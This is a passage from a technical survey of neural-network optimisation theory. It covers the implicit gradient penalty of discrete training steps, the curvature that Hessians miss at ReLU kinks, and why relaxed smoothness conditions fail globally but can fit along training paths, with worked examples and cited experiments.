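Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, use symmetry to find a function that training with finite steps descends. They look for a continuous path that matches the discrete steps more closely than gradient flow does. If a step is −ηU, let the path follow

dθ/dt = −η(U + C),

where C is a small correction and one unit of time is one step. Over one unit, the path moves by −η(U + C) + ½η²JU, plus terms of order η³. Setting this equal to −ηU gives C = (η/2)JU.

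The next step needs symmetry. The gradient of ½‖U‖² is always JᵀU, with the Jacobian transposed. If J is symmetric, this equals JU, so the correction is the gradient of (η/4)‖U‖². For gradient descent on a loss f, the path therefore follows gradient flow on

f + (η/4)‖∇f‖².

The extra term penalises large gradients. Ziyin and colleagues prove that three other measures of irreversibility lead to the same term when η is small. One compares the starting point with the point reached after a training step forward and a step back. Another measures entropy production after adding a little artificial noise.

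The formula (η/4)‖U‖² fails for the two-player game because J isn't symmetric. With U = (y, −x), the formula would give the correction (η/2)(x, y), which pulls the players inwards. The true correction, (η/2)JU = −(η/2)(x, y), pushes them outwards, consistent with the spiral. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that for updates that aren't gradients, the correction still exists as a vector but generally isn't the gradient of any function.

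Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) had already worked out the corrections for games in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*. When two players have opposite losses and move at the same time, each player's correction reduces its own gradient but increases its opponent's. This can make a stable game unstable. For example, suppose we add 0.045x² to the first player's loss in the game above and 0.045y² to the second player's. The players spiral in to the origin if the steps are infinitely small, but with η = 0.2 each step multiplies x² + y² by about 1.004, so they spiral out.

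The same problem can arise with a single loss. Rosca and colleagues split a network into two parts and updated them in turn, each time using the gradient of the shared loss. When the learning rates are equal, the correction for the second part includes a term that rewards larger gradients in the first. On MNIST, updating the parts in turn produced larger gradients and less stable training than updating them together.

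For ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss, Schwarz's theorem guarantees the symmetry that the theory of Ziyin and colleagues assumes. Their other conditions are more restrictive. The formal results require U to be Lipschitz over the whole parameter space, which even the two-weight loss violates, and sufficiently smooth, which rules out ReLU kinks. For example, ½(|w| + 1)² has a kink at w = 0. Gradient flow on the corrected loss settles at the minimum there, but actual gradient descent with η = 0.2 alternates between ±0.111, as an earlier table showed.

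They also say that the theory can cover Adam if its update has a symmetric Jacobian, possibly after adding variables such as the running averages to the state. Momentum makes this difficult. On the loss ½hθ² with h > 0, raising the averaged gradient m lowers the next θ, while raising θ raises the next m. These two effects are the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian, and they have opposite signs, so rescaling m cannot make them equal.

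The paper's main numerical check uses a quadratic loss, whose Jacobian is constant and symmetric, so it tests the algebra where the assumptions hold exactly. A second experiment trains a small transformer with Adam to reverse sequences of 16 tokens. After 1,000 steps, the researchers raised the learning rate fivefold in some runs and lowered it fivefold in others. The squared size of the updates, relative to the learning rate, was smaller in the runs with the higher rate, while a linear model showed the opposite. This agrees with the theory's prediction that larger steps push training towards regions with small gradients. But the theorem doesn't cover Adam's usual update, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the symmetry-based proof.

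*Neural Thermodynamics I* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025), an earlier version of the theory, treats fixed preconditioners more directly. It replaces the learning rate with a fixed symmetric matrix Λ and obtains the extra term ¼∇fᵀΛ∇f. This works even though ΛH is usually asymmetric, because the preconditioned method is gradient descent in different coordinates. The proof assumes a bounded third derivative, but the paper then applies the result to ReLU networks, which do not meet that condition at activation boundaries.

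### Asymmetry from numerical error

A computed Hessian can be slightly asymmetric even when the true one is symmetric. Suppose a program estimates the Hessian by moving one weight by ε and dividing the change in the gradient by ε. For the two-weight loss at (2, 1), both mixed derivatives are exactly 3, but moving a gives an estimate of 3 + ε and moving b gives 3 + 2ε. This error comes from the third derivatives and would occur even in exact arithmetic.

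Rounding adds a separate error that grows as ε shrinks. A 32-bit number has a relative rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so rounding a gradient component near 1 and then dividing by ε = 0.001 gives an error of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵. Automatic differentiation avoids dividing by ε, but it still rounds intermediate results and may add numbers in a different order for the two mixed derivatives.

Rounding errors also make the directions in Lanczos gradually stop being perpendicular, and the algorithm can then report several copies of the same eigenvalue. Programs prevent this by removing each new direction's overlap with all the earlier ones, which loses much of the memory saving.

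The usual way to correct a slightly asymmetric matrix is to average it with its transpose. This is reasonable for numerical noise, but it would also remove genuine asymmetry. For example, it would turn the Jacobian of the two-player game into the zero matrix. Repeating the calculation with 64-bit numbers helps distinguish the two, because asymmetry caused by rounding shrinks sharply while genuine asymmetry stays the same size.

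## What a computed Hessian leaves out

For a ReLU network, training software returns a symmetric Hessian because it ignores the kinks. The curvature this leaves out has no effect at a typical point on a fixed training set, but it can change the size and even the sign of the average loss's curvature. Splitting the Hessian into a part from the error function and a part from the network helps show where the missing curvature belongs.

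### The Gauss-Newton split

Let z be the network's outputs on an example, J the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and H_z the Hessian of the error function with respect to the outputs. Applying the chain rule twice gives

∇²f = JᵀH_zJ + Σₖ (∂f/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ.

The first term is the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, the Hessian the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues if the error function is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The second term, called the *model term* here, contains the network's own second derivatives. Each is multiplied by the slope of the error, so the model term is zero when the network fits every example exactly.

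For the two-weight loss L(a, b), the output is ab and J is (b, a), so the two terms are:

| Term | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | b², ab | ab, a² |
| Model | 0, ab − 1 | ab − 1, 0 |

The sum of the Gauss-Newton term and the model term has off-diagonal entries 2ab − 1, as in the table of derivatives in the first section. At any minimum, ab = 1 and only the Gauss-Newton term remains. At the saddle point a = b = 0, the Gauss-Newton term is zero, so the Hessian's eigenvalues, 1 and −1, come entirely from the model term. An algorithm that used only the Gauss-Newton term would treat the saddle as flat.

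### Where the activation's second derivative enters

Take a network with one hidden unit, input 1 and output z = vφ(w), where φ is the activation function. The second derivatives of its output are

- ∂²z/∂w² = vφ″(w)
- ∂²z/∂w∂v = φ′(w)
- ∂²z/∂v² = 0.

Only the first contains φ″. In a deep fully connected network, every second derivative with respect to two weights in the same layer also contains φ″. Second derivatives with respect to weights in different layers contain terms with φ″ and terms without it.

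A ReLU has φ″ = 0 on both sides of its kink, but its model term is not zero. In the example, the mixed derivative φ′(w) equals 1 when the unit is on. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, 2026) distinguishes the Hessian with respect to the weights from the Hessian with respect to the activations inside the network. If every operation is linear in its inputs between kinks, the activation Hessian reduces to its Gauss-Newton part there, but the weight Hessian generally does not.

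### An experiment on sharpness penalties

Researchers often drop the model term because it vanishes at a perfect fit. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, found that it can matter a great deal during training. They added a gradient penalty, ρ‖∇f‖, to the loss, with the aim of steering training towards flatter regions. The gradient of this penalty is

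ρH∇f/‖∇f‖,

so every update contains a product with the Hessian H.

Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with either ReLU or GELU activations. Without the penalty, the ResNet-50 reached 76.8% test accuracy on ImageNet with either activation. As the penalty strength ρ rose to 0.1, accuracy improved with GELU but fell with ReLU.

GELU and ReLU differ in more than their second derivatives, so the researchers also kept each activation's values and slopes and changed only the second derivative that the software used. A "diminished" GELU, whose second derivative was set to zero, did about as badly as ReLU. An "augmented" ReLU, whose second derivative was a bell-shaped bump around zero with area 1, nearly matched GELU. This is strong evidence that the second derivative caused the difference, at least for these image classifiers.

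The shape of the activation function's second derivative also affected accuracy under the gradient penalty. GELUs with a steepness setting β approach the ReLU as β grows. Accuracy fell as β increased when the penalty was used, but hardly changed without it. At large β, the second derivative is very large only for the few inputs near zero, so the model term gives noisy information about the surrounding loss.

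Sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method, worked with both activations. It moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it at the original weights. The difference between the gradients at the two points includes any jump in the gradient at a kink between them, so the method captures curvature that a Hessian computed at one point misses.

A second set of experiments tested weight noise. Adding random noise of variance σ² to each weight raises the average loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries. The classical analysis keeps only the Gauss-Newton part of the trace. Dauphin and colleagues found that penalising that part alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%, while penalising the whole trace, or simply adding the noise, helped little. They conclude that the model term is useful in the update but that training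 suffers when the penalty shrinks it. The two trace penalties used different random estimates, but doubling the number of samples for the full trace did not change its result.

### What automatic differentiation returns

Automatic differentiation first computes the ReLU's slope, which is 0 or 1. To get second derivatives, it differentiates that slope and obtains 0 everywhere, including at the jump. The result is the regular Hessian described in the previous section.

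In the earlier example, ½(|w| + 1)², the gradient changes by 2.2 between w = −0.1 and w = 0.1. The regular Hessian, which is 1, accounts for only 0.2 of that change. It leaves out the gradient's jump of 2 at the kink.

Bolshim and Kugaevskikh stress that software sets the second derivative to zero at a kink only by convention. The resulting value need not be a second derivative in the ordinary sense or in Clarke's. The theory of conservative fields justifies the first derivatives that backpropagation returns, but it gives no general guarantee for second derivatives or for the convergence of Newton's method.

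### The missing term for one unit

A single kink makes the gradient jump. When the loss is averaged over many inputs, each with its kink at a slightly different parameter setting, these jumps add up to ordinary curvature. Itin calculates the size of this curvature.

Let u be the input to a ReLU, and suppose that it varies across examples with probability density p. A parameter change shifts u by a small amount d > 0. The linear prediction for the new output is ReLU(u) + d if the unit was on, and 0 if it was off. There are three cases:

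- If u > 0, the unit stays on and the prediction is exact.
- If u < −d, the unit stays off and the prediction is exact.
- If −d < u < 0, the unit turns on. The prediction is 0, but the output is u + d.

The average error is therefore the integral of (u + d)p(u) from −d to 0. If the density is smooth, p(u) is close to p(0) over this short interval, and the integral of u + d is the area of a triangle with base and height d. The average output thus exceeds the linear prediction by about

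d²p(0)/2.

A negative shift gives the same result, because the units that turn off have outputs slightly above the prediction.

For a standard normal input, p(0) is about 0.399, so a shift of 0.1 adds about 0.002. This comes from the 4% of inputs that cross the kink, with an average error of 0.05 each. The average output therefore has second derivative p(0) with respect to the shift. Averaging the ReLU's computed second derivatives over inputs gives 0 instead, because the second derivative for each input is 0 almost everywhere.

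With softplus, the two agree. Its second derivative is a bump of area 1 around zero, so when the bump is narrow, the average of this derivative over inputs is close to p(0), the density at zero. Itin proves that the average second-order term is correct for a softplus of any steepness, and that the remaining error is at most |d|³/6 times the largest slope of the density.

Estimating this average with a steep softplus takes many inputs, however. For standard normal inputs and a steepness of 100, a typical error of 10% takes about 4,000 independent inputs. At a steepness of 1,000 it takes about 42,000, because most inputs miss the bump and the few that hit it have very large second derivatives. This noise hurt the steep GELUs in the experiment above. The augmented ReLU avoided it with a wide bump, which makes the average steadier but loses some accuracy about the kink's location.

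### Average curvature and finite datasets

The formula describes an average over a smooth density. A fixed dataset has only finitely many values of u, and for a small enough d none of them lies between −d and 0. The linear prediction is then exact for every example. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution:

| Shift d | Expected number of units switched on | Average error from the formula | Chance that the actual error is exactly zero |
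|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.002 | negligible |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.00002 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0000002 | 67% |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.000000002 | 96% |

At a typical parameter setting, the regular Hessian of the loss on a finite dataset is the exact Hessian, but it may predict the loss correctly only over a tiny distance. The average formula is more accurate over a step long enough to switch many units on or off.

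Itin uses the term population Hessian for the Hessian of the loss averaged over the input distribution. The *singular curvature* is the population Hessian minus the average regular Hessian.

The sign of the omitted term depends on the error at the kink. For example, suppose a unit has bias b, a standard normal input x and a target of 1, so that the loss is ½(ReLU(x + b) − 1)². At b = 0, the computed Hessian is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which averages to 0.5. At the kink, the output is 1 below the target, so turning the unit on changes the slope of the loss from 0 to −1. This jump contributes −p(0), or about −0.4, where p is the density of x. The true curvature of the average loss is about 0.1, a fifth of the computed value.

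The contribution would instead be positive if the output at the kink were too high, and zero if the network already fit the examples there.

### A closed form for small ReLU networks

Itin also derives the singular curvature of ReLU committees, which are networks with one hidden layer that output a weighted sum of ReLU units. A "student" committee learns from targets produced by a fixed "teacher" committee on normally distributed inputs. The student divides each hidden weight vector by its length, so only the vector's direction affects the output.

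With one unit in each network, let θ be the angle between their weight vectors, r the length of the student's vector, and o and o* the output weights. For a small movement t perpendicular to the student's vector, the singular curvature is

−(o o* sin θ / 2πr²) (‖t‖² + (t · e)²),

where e is the unit vector perpendicular to the student's vector that points towards the teacher's.

Suppose o = o* = r = 1, the two vectors are at right angles, and the student turns directly towards the teacher. The formula then gives −0.318. Adding this to the average regular curvature of 0.159 gives a true curvature of −0.159. Automatic differentiation would give a positive curvature even though the average loss curves downward.

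The reason is the same as in the bias example. On the student's boundary, the student outputs zero while the teacher's output is positive for half the inputs, so the student's output is too low on average. The singular curvature disappears when the student's direction matches the teacher's, where the error is zero, and also when the two directions are exactly opposite.

In a larger committee, the other student units may push the output above the target at the boundary, so the signs can differ between units. The singular part has no entries linking different hidden units, because each unit's kink depends only on its own weights. Itin evaluated the formula for committees of one, three and four units, with mixed-sign output weights. The eigenvalues of the singular part ranged from −0.95 to +0.07. A separate numerical calculation with 4 million random inputs agreed to within 0.004 on entries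 between 0.47 and 0.78.

These settings were fixed by hand. When a ReLU committee was trained with stochastic gradient descent, the singular curvature along the steps was only −2.1% of the regular curvature, almost exactly as the formula predicted. So the effect can be large at some parameter settings but small along a particular training path.

### Boundary curvature in image classifiers

No closed form exists for a deep image classifier, but the boundary term can be detected from how the error in a quadratic prediction changes with step length. Itin moved the weights a fraction of the way along each step an optimiser would take, and compared the change in loss with the quadratic prediction from the regular Hessian. Curvature missing from that Hessian produces an error proportional to the square of the distance moved. The prediction's curvature term scales the same way, so the ratio of the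 error to this term stays constant as the step shrinks. For a smooth loss, the ratio shrinks towards zero with the step.

The table shows this ratio for networks trained on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent. The smaller network has about 44,000 parameters and the larger one about 176,000. The learning rate multiplied by the weight decay was either 0.0001 or 0.001.

| Network | Rate × decay | Activation | Full step | One sixteenth of a step |
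|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0001 | ReLU | −0.105 | −0.093 |
| Small | 0.0001 | Softplus, steepness 2 | −0.048 | −0.003 |
| Small | 0.0001 | Softplus, steepness 20 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
| Small | 0.001 | ReLU | −0.237 | −0.120 |
| Small | 0.001 | Softplus, steepness 2 | −0.141 | −0.010 |
| Small | 0.001 | Softplus, steepness 20 | −0.130 | −0.011 |
| Larger | 0.0001 | ReLU | −0.732 | −0.600 |
| Larger | 0.0001 | Softplus, steepness 2 | −0.109 | −0.008 |

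With ReLU, the ratio levels off well below zero, so the regular Hessian overestimates the curvature along the step. The overestimate is roughly 10% in the small network at the lower setting. At the higher setting, about half of the full-step error comes from the boundaries and the rest from smooth changes in the loss. With softplus, the ratio is nearly zero for short steps, even at a steepness of 20, where a typical step shifts the units' inputs by more than the width of the smoothed kink.

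In the larger ReLU network, the regular Hessian overestimates the curvature by a factor of almost four. That figure is less certain than the results for the small network because it comes from a single run in which two measurements of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue conflicted.

Experiments with momentum used a second test. If the error grows as a power of the distance, the slope of the error at the end of the step, divided by the error there, equals that power. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was between 2.0 and 2.2 for ReLU networks, close to the 2 expected from boundary curvature. Softplus networks gave about 2.8 to 2.9, near the 3 expected for a cubic error.

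On CIFAR-100 the ReLU results were unclear. At the lower learning rate, the error was +0.034 for one random seed and −0.033 for another. At the higher rate, Itin could not separate the boundary part from the smooth part. The output layer was also scaled differently than on CIFAR-10, so the dataset may not be the only reason the results were unclear.

Boundary curvature in image classifiers can also be positive. Itin measured a positive boundary contribution in a very small network trained on part of CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with a ratio of 0.06 to 0.09 for short steps. These results show that the boundary term can matter at ordinary step sizes, but they do not give a correction that suits every ReLU network.

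### A test-error estimate that drifts

Some algorithms use the activation's second derivative directly. In *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Han and Imaizumi (2025) developed a way to estimate a network's error on new data at every training step without a separate test set. Their theory covers fixed-width networks when the numbers of examples and input features grow together.

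The training examples have already influenced the weights, so the error on them usually underestimates the error on new examples. The algorithm corrects for this by tracking how each example's contribution to the gradient changes when the first layer's output changes. That calculation contains φ″ and averages over the training examples.

In the main experiments, with 300 examples, 600 features and a smooth activation, the estimate closely followed the true error. Another experiment used a two-layer ReLU network with φ″ set to zero. Over 50 training steps, the estimate fluctuated widely, and its average over 120 repetitions drifted away from the true error. Gradient descent does not use φ″, so setting it to zero affected the estimate but not the training.

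Replacing the kink with a short curve fixed the problem. The smoothed activation was 0 for negative u, u²/2 for u between 0 and 1, and u − ½ above 1. Its second derivative still jumps, which the theorem does not allow, but the estimate was accurate. This suggests that the algorithm can tolerate a jump in the second derivative but not the omission of all the curvature at the kink. Han and Imaizumi conclude that ReLU networks need a further correction. Itin's calculation suggests that this correction should include the density of the unit's inputs at zero, because the average of φ″ for a ReLU equals that density rather than 0.

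### A differential equation solved with the wrong gradient

Zeroed second derivatives can also corrupt ordinary first-order training, if the loss itself contains a derivative of the network. Rowan (2025), in *On the Failure of ReLU Activation for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, studied the Deep Ritz method, which trains a network u(x) to solve a differential equation by minimising an energy. In the test problem, the energy was

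∫₀¹ (½u′(x)² − b(x)u(x)) dx, with b(x) = 100 sin(3πx).

The energy contains only the first derivative of u in x, which a ReLU network has almost everywhere. But training also differentiates the energy with respect to the weights, which brings in the second derivative of the activation.

For example, let u(x) = a·ReLU(x − c) be a single unit, and keep only the first part of the energy. The slope u′ is a to the right of c and 0 to the left, so the energy is ½a²(1 − c) and its derivative with respect to c is −½a². Automatic differentiation treats u′ as constant on each side of the kink, so it returns 0 instead of −½a².

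Rowan trained a network with 50 ReLU units for 5,000 steps with Adam. The network settled on a jagged and inaccurate solution, while a tanh network of the same size solved the problem. The ReLU network could represent the solution, as it did when trained directly on the correct values. But when Rowan started the energy training from that solution, the updates increased the energy and led back to the same poor result.

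Two changes fixed the training. The first replaced ReLU with squared ReLU, whose slope has no jump, and performed as well as tanh. The second kept ReLU but estimated each derivative by finite differences, moving one weight up and down by 0.001 and dividing the difference in energy by 0.002. This lowered the energy to about the level of the directly fitted network and made the solution smoother. However, it requires two energy evaluations per weight for every update, which would be far too slow for a large network.

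Finite differences succeed here partly because the program approximates the integral by a sum over 250 points. In the one-unit example, this sum is a step function of c that jumps only when the kink passes one of the points. Automatic differentiation correctly returns zero for the sum's derivative between jumps, but that value is useless as an estimate of the integral's derivative. Moving c by 0.001 each way takes the kink across a point about half the time. The finite-difference estimate is twice the true slope when this happens and zero otherwise, so it is right on average but noisy.

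Rowan also plotted the energy around the correct solution and found a rough surface for ReLU and a much smoother one for squared ReLU. Supplying the missing derivative corrects the average direction of training but does not remove that roughness.

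## Whether curvature is bounded

The curvature of an ordinary network's loss has no bound that holds for all weights, even if every activation function is smooth. If the network is smooth, the curvature is bounded on any closed, bounded set of weights, and the curvature that researchers estimate during training is usually finite. But these estimates depend on the step size as well as the loss. Several relaxed curvature conditions fit the estimates along a training path but fail at other weights.

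### Curvature grows with the weights

When both weights of the two-weight loss L(a, b) equal t, the Hessian has diagonal entries t² and off-diagonal entries 2t² − 1, so its eigenvalues are 3t² − 1 and 1 − t². For t ≥ 1, the sharpness is 3t² − 1, which is 2 at t = 1, 299 at t = 10, and grows without bound as t increases.

Sharpness grows faster with the size of the weights in deeper networks. If the output is a product of ten weights, doubling every weight from 1 to 2 raises the sharpness from 10 to about 5 million. With two weights, the same doubling raises it only from 2 to 11.

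These networks have no activation function, but adding a smooth one doesn't bound the curvature. For example, the loss ½(a·tanh(b) − 1)² has second derivative a² with respect to b at b = 0, even though tanh and its first two derivatives never exceed 1 in absolute value. The chain rule multiplies the activation's derivatives by other weights, which can be arbitrarily large.

Smooth activations help bound the curvature near a given starting point. *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations* (2022) proves that, with high probability for a wide network, the loss is L-smooth within a ball around the random initial weights. With a suitable initialisation, L grows only polynomially with depth, and one part of it shrinks in proportion to 1/√width.

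Another approach is to let the bound grow with the weights. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) uses bounds that are polynomials in the parameter norms. For the two-weight loss, the norm of the Hessian is at most 1 + 2(a² + b²). Such a bound holds for all weights, but a convergence proof that relies on it must also control how large the weights become.

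### Weights followed by normalisation

Normalisation reverses the pattern, so that curvature is largest where the weights are small. Suppose a network divides a weight vector w by its length before using it. Multiplying w by a positive number c then leaves the loss unchanged:

f(cw) = f(w).

Differentiating f(cw) = f(w) with respect to w gives c∇f(cw) = ∇f(w), and each further derivative puts another factor of c on the left. For a fixed direction of w, the gradient therefore scales as 1/‖w‖, the Hessian as 1/‖w‖² and the third derivative as 1/‖w‖³.

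For example, let w have two entries and let the loss be half the squared distance between w/‖w‖ and a target vector of length one. The loss equals 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and the target.

| Length of w | Gradient length at φ = 90° | Sharpness at φ = 0 | Largest third-derivative entry at φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
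| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |

Gradient descent tends to move away from the sharp region near w = 0. The loss is constant along each ray from the origin, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. A step of size η therefore changes the squared length from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + η²‖∇f‖². Weight decay has the opposite effect because it shrinks the weights at every step.

The small constant ε keeps these derivatives finite at w = 0, but they can still be large. Changing ε is equivalent to rescaling w by √ε, so reducing ε from 1 to 10⁻⁵ multiplies the largest Hessian by 100,000 and the largest third derivative by about 32 million. Many networks contain both normalised and unnormalised weights, so their curvature can grow in both ways.

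### Letting curvature grow with the gradient

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed a weaker assumption than L-smoothness, called (L₀, L₁)-smoothness. It requires

‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(θ)‖

for two fixed constants. With L₁ = 0 it reduces to L-smoothness. With L₁ > 0 it allows the curvature to be large wherever the gradient is also large. For example, the second derivative of x⁴ is 12x², which has no upper limit, but it is always at most 16 + 4|x|³, so x⁴ satisfies the condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1.

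The purpose was to explain gradient clipping. If the curvature is about L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖, a reasonable step size is one over that number. The parameters then move a distance of

‖∇f‖ / (L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖),

which is always below 1/L₁. When the gradient is small, this is ordinary gradient descent with step size 1/L₀. When it is large, the distance levels off, much as it does with clipping. A fixed step size has to be small enough for the steepest region and is then needlessly slow in the flatter ones.

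The motivating evidence came from recurrent language models, where the estimated curvature rose and fell with the gradient during training. In *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues also cite recurrent networks, including LSTMs (which have a gated memory), as cases where L-smoothness fails and a relaxed condition fits. The thesis *Adaptive Strategies in Non-convex Optimization* (2023) reports that transformers fit the condition too, but that the gradient's entries changed at very different rates, especially between layers. It therefore gives each parameter its own constants.

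Apidopoulos, Lytras and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Taming stochastic gradient descent*, use the condition to study whether stochastic gradient descent converges and avoids saddle points when gradients can grow exponentially.

### Why the condition fails globally

The two-weight loss refutes (L₀, L₁)-smoothness in two lines:

- Along the curve ab = 1 the gradient is zero, so the condition requires the sharpness there to be at most L₀.
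- The sharpness there is a² + b², which is 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and grows without limit.

Replacing L₁‖∇f‖ with another continuous function of the gradient's length doesn't help, since any such function has only one value at zero. The normalised example also violates any such bound, because its minima have zero gradient and a sharpness of 1/‖w‖², which grows without limit as ‖w‖ shrinks.

Cooper's *A Theoretical Study of the (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness Condition in Deep Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for feedforward networks of depth at least two, trained with squared error or cross-entropy. Cooper's companion paper, *An empirical study of the (L₀, L₁)-smoothness condition*, tests the condition numerically in the same setting, and the results also suggest that it fails.

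The two-line argument uses exact minima, which cross-entropy often lacks. Patel and Varner give a counterexample that doesn't need them. They train a network with four weights and no activation functions to classify two examples. Up to a shift and a scale factor, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−x₁x₂x₃x₄)).

They evaluate it at the weights (1/n, 1, 1, n log n), whose product is log n. As n grows, the loss falls towards zero, the gradient grows slowly and the curvature grows very quickly:

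| n | Loss | Gradient length | Curvature along the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 2.11 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 4.56 | 2,079 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 6.90 | 47,622 |

The gradient grows like log n and the curvature like n(log n)², which eventually exceeds any power of log n, so the curvature has no bound of the form C₀ + C₁‖∇f‖^ρ for any exponent ρ. Patel and Varner extend the proof to linear networks of any width with at least four layers, including ones with biases. Of the conditions they compare, these losses satisfy only local Lipschitz continuity of the gradient. They recommend checking that a smoothness condition holds for the relevant class of networks before using it in a proof.

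*Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) relaxes smoothness in a different way, replacing the quadratic bound on the linear approximation's error with a more general function of the step. This function can include a constant, so the condition allows kinks. The paper claims the condition only on a bounded region of parameters, and the two-weight loss needs that restriction. If the second weight increases by s from (a, 1/a), the linear approximation predicts no change, but the loss rises to a²s²/2. For a fixed s, this error grows without limit as a increases, so no function of the step alone can bound it.

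### How a condition can fail globally and fit a path

A global condition must hold at every weight setting, but a training run visits only a thin path through them. On the diagonal a = b, the two-weight loss satisfies (L₀, L₁)-smoothness with L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 1. The same constants fail badly at minima where one weight is much larger than the other:

| Weights (a, b) | Gradient length | Sharpness | Bound: 4 + gradient length | Holds? |
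|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| (1.6, 1.6) | 3.5 | 6.7 | 7.5 | yes |
| (3, 3) | 33.9 | 26 | 37.9 | yes |
| (10, 10) | 1,400 | 299 | 1,404 | yes |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 100.01 | 4 | no |
| (100, 0.01) | 0 | 10,000 | 4 | no |

Gradient descent that starts on the diagonal stays there because the two weights receive equal updates. Curvature measurements along every such run would satisfy the condition.

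Runs that start elsewhere also tend to avoid the worst minima. Each gradient step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by

1 − η²(ab − 1)²,

so small steps shrink it slightly, and gradient flow leaves it unchanged. A minimum with imbalance D has sharpness √(D² + 4). Under gradient flow, a run that starts with an imbalance of at most 1 in size and reaches a minimum therefore ends with a sharpness of at most 2.24. A run that starts at (10, 0) has an imbalance of 100 and ends with a sharpness of about 100.02. The bound is real, but it comes from the starting point and the training algorithm as well as from the loss.

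A theorem can use this kind of bound if it proves that the weights stay balanced or states this as an assumption. A good fit along a few measured paths doesn't justify the inequality for all weights, or show whether it would still hold after a change in initialisation or step size.

### Tying curvature to the excess loss

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, replace the gradient in the condition with the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum value f*:

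‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(f(θ) − f*).

This condition is called (H₀, H₁)-smoothness. Every (L₀, L₁)-smooth function satisfies it, with suitable constants. If two functions satisfy it, so does their sum. The sum of two (L₀, L₁)-smooth functions, however, can fail to be (L₀, L₁)-smooth, because their gradients can cancel while their curvatures add up. Whether sums preserve the condition matters because a training loss is an average over many examples.

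The condition is also consistent with learning-rate warm-up, in which step sizes start small and increase. The length of the gradient sometimes rises early in training, so (L₀, L₁)-smoothness would imply smaller steps just when practitioners use larger ones. The excess loss usually falls, so this condition allows larger steps. On the diagonal of the two-weight loss, 2 divided by the sharpness rises from 0.077 at t = 3 to 1 at the minimum. Alimisis and colleagues prove that, on functions satisfying the condition, gradient descent converges faster with warm-up than with a fixed step size. For general non-convex functions, gradient descent with a fixed step size can need a number of steps that grows almost as the square of the initial excess loss.

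This condition also fails globally. The two-weight loss has zero excess loss everywhere on the curve ab = 1, but its sharpness is unbounded there. Proofs for networks therefore need either balanced weights or a penalty on large weights. The two-weight loss shows how each restriction works.

When the weights are balanced (a = b = t) and t is at least 1, the sharpness 3t² − 1 equals 2 + 3√(2f), where f is the loss. This is at most 3.5 + 3f, so the condition holds on the diagonal with H₀ = 3.5 and H₁ = 3.

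With a penalty, the loss becomes

f(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2 + (λ/2)(a² + b²), with λ > 0.

The penalty alone ensures that a² + b² is at most 2f/λ. Substituting this into the earlier polynomial bound shows that the norm of the Hessian is at most

1 + λ + 4f/λ.

This holds for all weights, but the factor in front of the loss is large when the penalty is weak. With λ = 0.0001, it is 40,000.

Alimisis and colleagues prove the penalised version for two-layer networks with smooth activations, using squared error or binary cross-entropy. For balanced weights, they cover deep linear networks and deep networks whose only nonlinearity is a leaky ReLU before the output layer. The leaky ReLU result can apply only where the Hessian exists, which is away from activation boundaries. With more nonlinear layers, they have to raise the excess loss to a power that depends on depth. They also show that (L₀, L₁)-smoothness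 fails for some simple two-layer networks under either restriction.

#### Fits on language and vision models

Alimisis and colleagues then compared estimated curvature with the training loss in transformers of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained the models on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using stochastic gradient descent with a small fixed step size of 0.0001. They estimated curvature by dividing the change in the gradient between consecutive steps by the distance the weights had moved.

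For much of early training, the estimate fell roughly in a straight line as the loss fell, but the very first steps did not fit the line. The paper suggests that a more complicated function of the loss may be necessary there. A ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, both trained on small ImageNet pictures, followed a similar line with much more scatter.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the plots because the two gradients in each estimate came from different batches of data, so their difference includes batch noise as well as the effect of curvature. If two batch gradients were unrelated but equally long, the estimate would be about √2/η, or 14,000 at this step size, even if the loss had no curvature. The straight-line relationship is a useful regularity of training, but these experiments do not show how much of it reflects the Hessian.

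### Separate constants for each layer

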